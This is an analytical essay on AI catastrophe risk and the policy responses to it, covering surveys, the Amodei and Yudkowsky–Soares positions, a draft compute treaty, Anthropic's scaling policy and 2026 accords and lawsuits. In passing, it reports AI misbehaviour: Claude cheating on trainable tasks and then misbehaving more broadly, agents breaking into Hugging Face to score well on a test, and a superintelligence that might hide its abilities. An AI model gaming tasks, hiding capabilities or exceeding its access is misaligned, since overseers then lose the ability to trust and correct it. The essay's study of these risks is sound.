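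A condition in a survey question can increase the share of people who predict harm. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reports that two-thirds of American adults think advanced AI is likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if developers build it without proper safeguards. Someone who expects good safeguards could agree without being worried.

Self-selection can have a far larger effect than any of these. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports 89 audience members' answers to almost the same question that had produced a median of 5% among AI researchers. Before the talk, their median was 50%. Their version of the question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded,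 and AI had advanced since 2023, but most of the tenfold difference probably comes from who chooses to attend a talk about a book with that title.

After the talk, the median rose to 70%, although 61% of the audience had not changed their answers and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved this far because people had chosen from broad ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and enough of them moved up to put the middle person in the next range. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

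## How companies, campaigners and governments have struck the balance

People who disagree about whether to build advanced AI sometimes agree about how dangerous it is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, and his company keeps building more capable models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite that estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and want governments to stop the work. The two figures measure slightly different risks, because civilisation could collapse and leave survivors. But the larger disagreement is over what would be lost by stopping, and whether anyone could make everyone stop.

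### The case for speed

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) expects AI to prevent deaths from causes ranging from car crashes to pandemics, and he calls the deaths that result from holding it back "a form of murder". In *Why AI Will Save the World*, also from 2023, he argues that the greatest danger is that China will get ahead. He dismisses the risk of extinction because he sees AI as code with no will to survive and considers the theory that it will kill people untestable. He thinks companies should be free to build AI as fast as they can, and that misuse should be punished under laws that mostly exist already.

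Andreessen's best example is nuclear power. He blames its slow growth on the precautionary principle, the idea that innovators should show that a technology is safe before they use it. Coal and oil supplied much of the energy instead, and their smoke has killed far more people than nuclear accidents have. The victims of that caution are easy to overlook because nobody can identify them individually.

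However, the victims of haste are just as hard to name in advance. Anyone who counts the deaths that a delay would probably cause also has to count the 82 million expected deaths from a 1% risk of extinction. AI can also be dangerous without wanting to survive. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem only to have been trying to do well on a test.

### Building with safeguards

Amodei shares many of these hopes. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, preventing most infectious disease and perhaps doubling the human lifespan.

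In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) illustrates the risks of advanced AI by imagining that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. They might have hostile aims of their own, work for terrorists or help a dictator take over the world. Even if they were peaceful, they might put everyone else out of work or destabilise the world by changing it too fast.

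On misuse, he argues that AI could give the ability to cause mass death to people who so far have only the motive. Those who have the ability today seldom want to use it, because someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose.

Amodei rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce AI that seeks power, but he thinks training is unpredictable. In one experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat and then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, apparently came to treat itself as a "bad person", and then misbehaved in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling it that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the tasks. Amodei thinks that developers can correct any such fault once they know about it, but that some may become obvious only when it is too late.

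His policy in early 2026 was to keep building AI, pay for safeguards voluntarily and support limited laws, starting with a requirement to disclose risks. He thought stricter laws should wait until there was stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger".

Häggström complains that Amodei dismisses the theory of instrumental convergence by appealing to his experience of building AI, without explaining what in that experience refutes it. He also thinks people might not notice a misaligned superintelligence, since it might hide its abilities. If he is right, the evidence Amodei was waiting for might never appear.

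Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for slower progress in AI's abilities, both because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face incident. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The essay proposes three steps:

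- AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying AI's dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers could learn much more from an extra year or two. This is close to Bostrom's advice to pause late.

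In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because it would give up AI's benefits and authoritarian states might build AI first. He also objects to treating the chance of disaster as fixed, since it depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems. On this view, a careful company can reduce the danger by taking part. If job candidates choose it for its safety practices and tell its rivals why, the rivals will copy those practices.

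This is a good objection to models that treat the risk as fixed. But Amodei concedes that a careful company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a leading company is the wrong one to decide how fast everyone should develop AI.

### The case for a ban

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If they are right, nobody would live to enjoy its possible benefits. They call for a worldwide halt to its development, with international monitoring of powerful chips and, as a last resort, military force against anyone who builds a forbidden data centre.

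Their case rests on how developers make AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers whose workings nobody fully understands, so developers cannot simply write in a goal and check that it is there. They also argue that engineers could not learn from a failure here, as they usually do, because nobody would survive it.

The weak point in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is their confidence that disaster would follow. Amodei argues that neat theories about AI have often turned out wrong, and that models seem to pick up a wide range of human motives from their training text instead of one narrow goal. If the chance of disaster were, say, 20%, the benefits would matter again. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a 20% chance of killing everyone is also a reason to stop.

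The people who signed a public statement in October 2025 don't need to settle that dispute. They want a ban on building superintelligence that would end only when scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports going ahead. The first condition addresses the danger and the second addresses consent, which Häggström found missing from Bostrom's calculations.

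Neither condition has a clear test. Experts disagree so much about what AI will do that a consensus might take decades, and a determined minority could perhaps prevent one forever. The signers can reply that drug companies also have to prove their products safe before selling them, even though an unsafe drug, unlike an unsafe AI, can kill only the people who take it. Their proposal would also leave narrower AI available for medicine and science.

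### What a treaty would give up

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, turned the idea into a draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited how much computation anyone could use to train an AI model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No restriction |
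| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

The upper limit is only about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which was already public, had used. People could still use existing models, but nobody could keep more than 16 of the leading AI chips of the time, together worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, because these would let developers build more capable AI within the limits.

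Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up America's technological lead, imposing costs on companies and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. It would also open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course opens more. The halt might last for decades.

How long a halt is justified depends on whose lives count. Someone who counts only deaths among people now alive, and assumes that superintelligence would prevent all such deaths, could justify a halt of about 13 years to remove a 10% risk of extinction, but not one of several decades. Someone who also counts future generations could easily justify several decades.

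Scher and colleagues argue that societies already take strict precautions, for example in the nuclear industry, against dangers hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly than a catastrophe from advanced AI.

They insist on a worldwide agreement because partial ones would gain little time. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, a developer elsewhere might catch up within a couple of years. They admit that the political will for a treaty doesn't exist yet, which supports Amodei's claim that a halt is infeasible. But his own plan also ends in an agreement with authoritarian governments, and that agreement would need verification too.

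### What happens when a company reaches its threshold

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it pledged to stop training any model that reached certain levels of ability unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

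*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post, says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change, replies that the company had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. That is a fair answer to the charge of bad faith, but it also means the original pledge was weakest in a race between developers, when people would most need it.

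Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects two years' progress in one, plausibly in large part because of automation. In the policy's example, a normal year's progress is the equivalent of nine times as much computing power, so two years' progress would be the equivalent of 9 × 9 = 81 times as much.

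On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's direction. Relying on expectations allows an earlier warning, because test scores improve only after the research behind them is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in the same filing that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check a private forecast, and the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means or how much faster it expects progress to become.

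The policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop at this point. Its plan is to:

- pursue ambitious research into protecting its systems from the world's best-equipped attackers
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for dangerous behaviour by staff or AI systems
- test its models' alignment systematically
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
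- report on all this, with at least one outside reviewer.

The policy recommends a higher standard for the industry as a whole, under which developers should be able to argue convincingly that their models haven't acquired dangerous goals, and that neither a hostile state nor a malicious insider could use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this standard on its own.

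Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead over every competitor, or when all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk and it can't yet do the same. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which may be the most dangerous situation. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. If it went ahead mainly because rivals were creating similar risks anyway, its board and an independent trust would have to approve.

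Anthropic defends its work by arguing that if careful companies stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The estimate that an American halt would gain only six months supports this. But every competing company can give the same reason for continuing, so the argument explains why nobody stops but doesn't show that continuing is safe.

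Companies also face financial pressure. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. In the same document, the company offers new shares worth $56 billion to $63 billion at the proposed prices.

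In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the first version of the filing, from October, to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI. A month earlier, Amodei had written that companies should pursue this "very carefully, if at all". In November he proposed legal speed limits to keep AI from taking over this work completely. His position is consistent if he wants everyone to slow down but won't slow down alone. Meanwhile, Anthropic is still pursuing the automation that he wants the law to restrain.

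### Voluntary accords and a lawsuit

Governments face the same problem. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's call for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint could prompt it to start racing. Supporters of the race can answer that intentions change faster than a country can regain a lost lead.

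Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with AI companies on 29 September 2026. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply. Having a safety team and an auditor does not commit a company to stop at any particular level of risk. The accord's main advantage is that it covers direct competitors, so none of them falls behind the others by hiring an auditor.

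Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reports that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the signers have good reason to fear that they would lose their position if they showed restraint.

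Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Such a framework could include the countries missing from Paris if they chose to join.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

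The companies can reply that a Californian court has no power over their Chinese competitors, and that punishing executives for honest warnings would discourage them from speaking up. Campaigners can still argue that the companies shouldn't be able to use their rivals as an excuse for imposing a danger on everyone without asking, when they have described that danger themselves.
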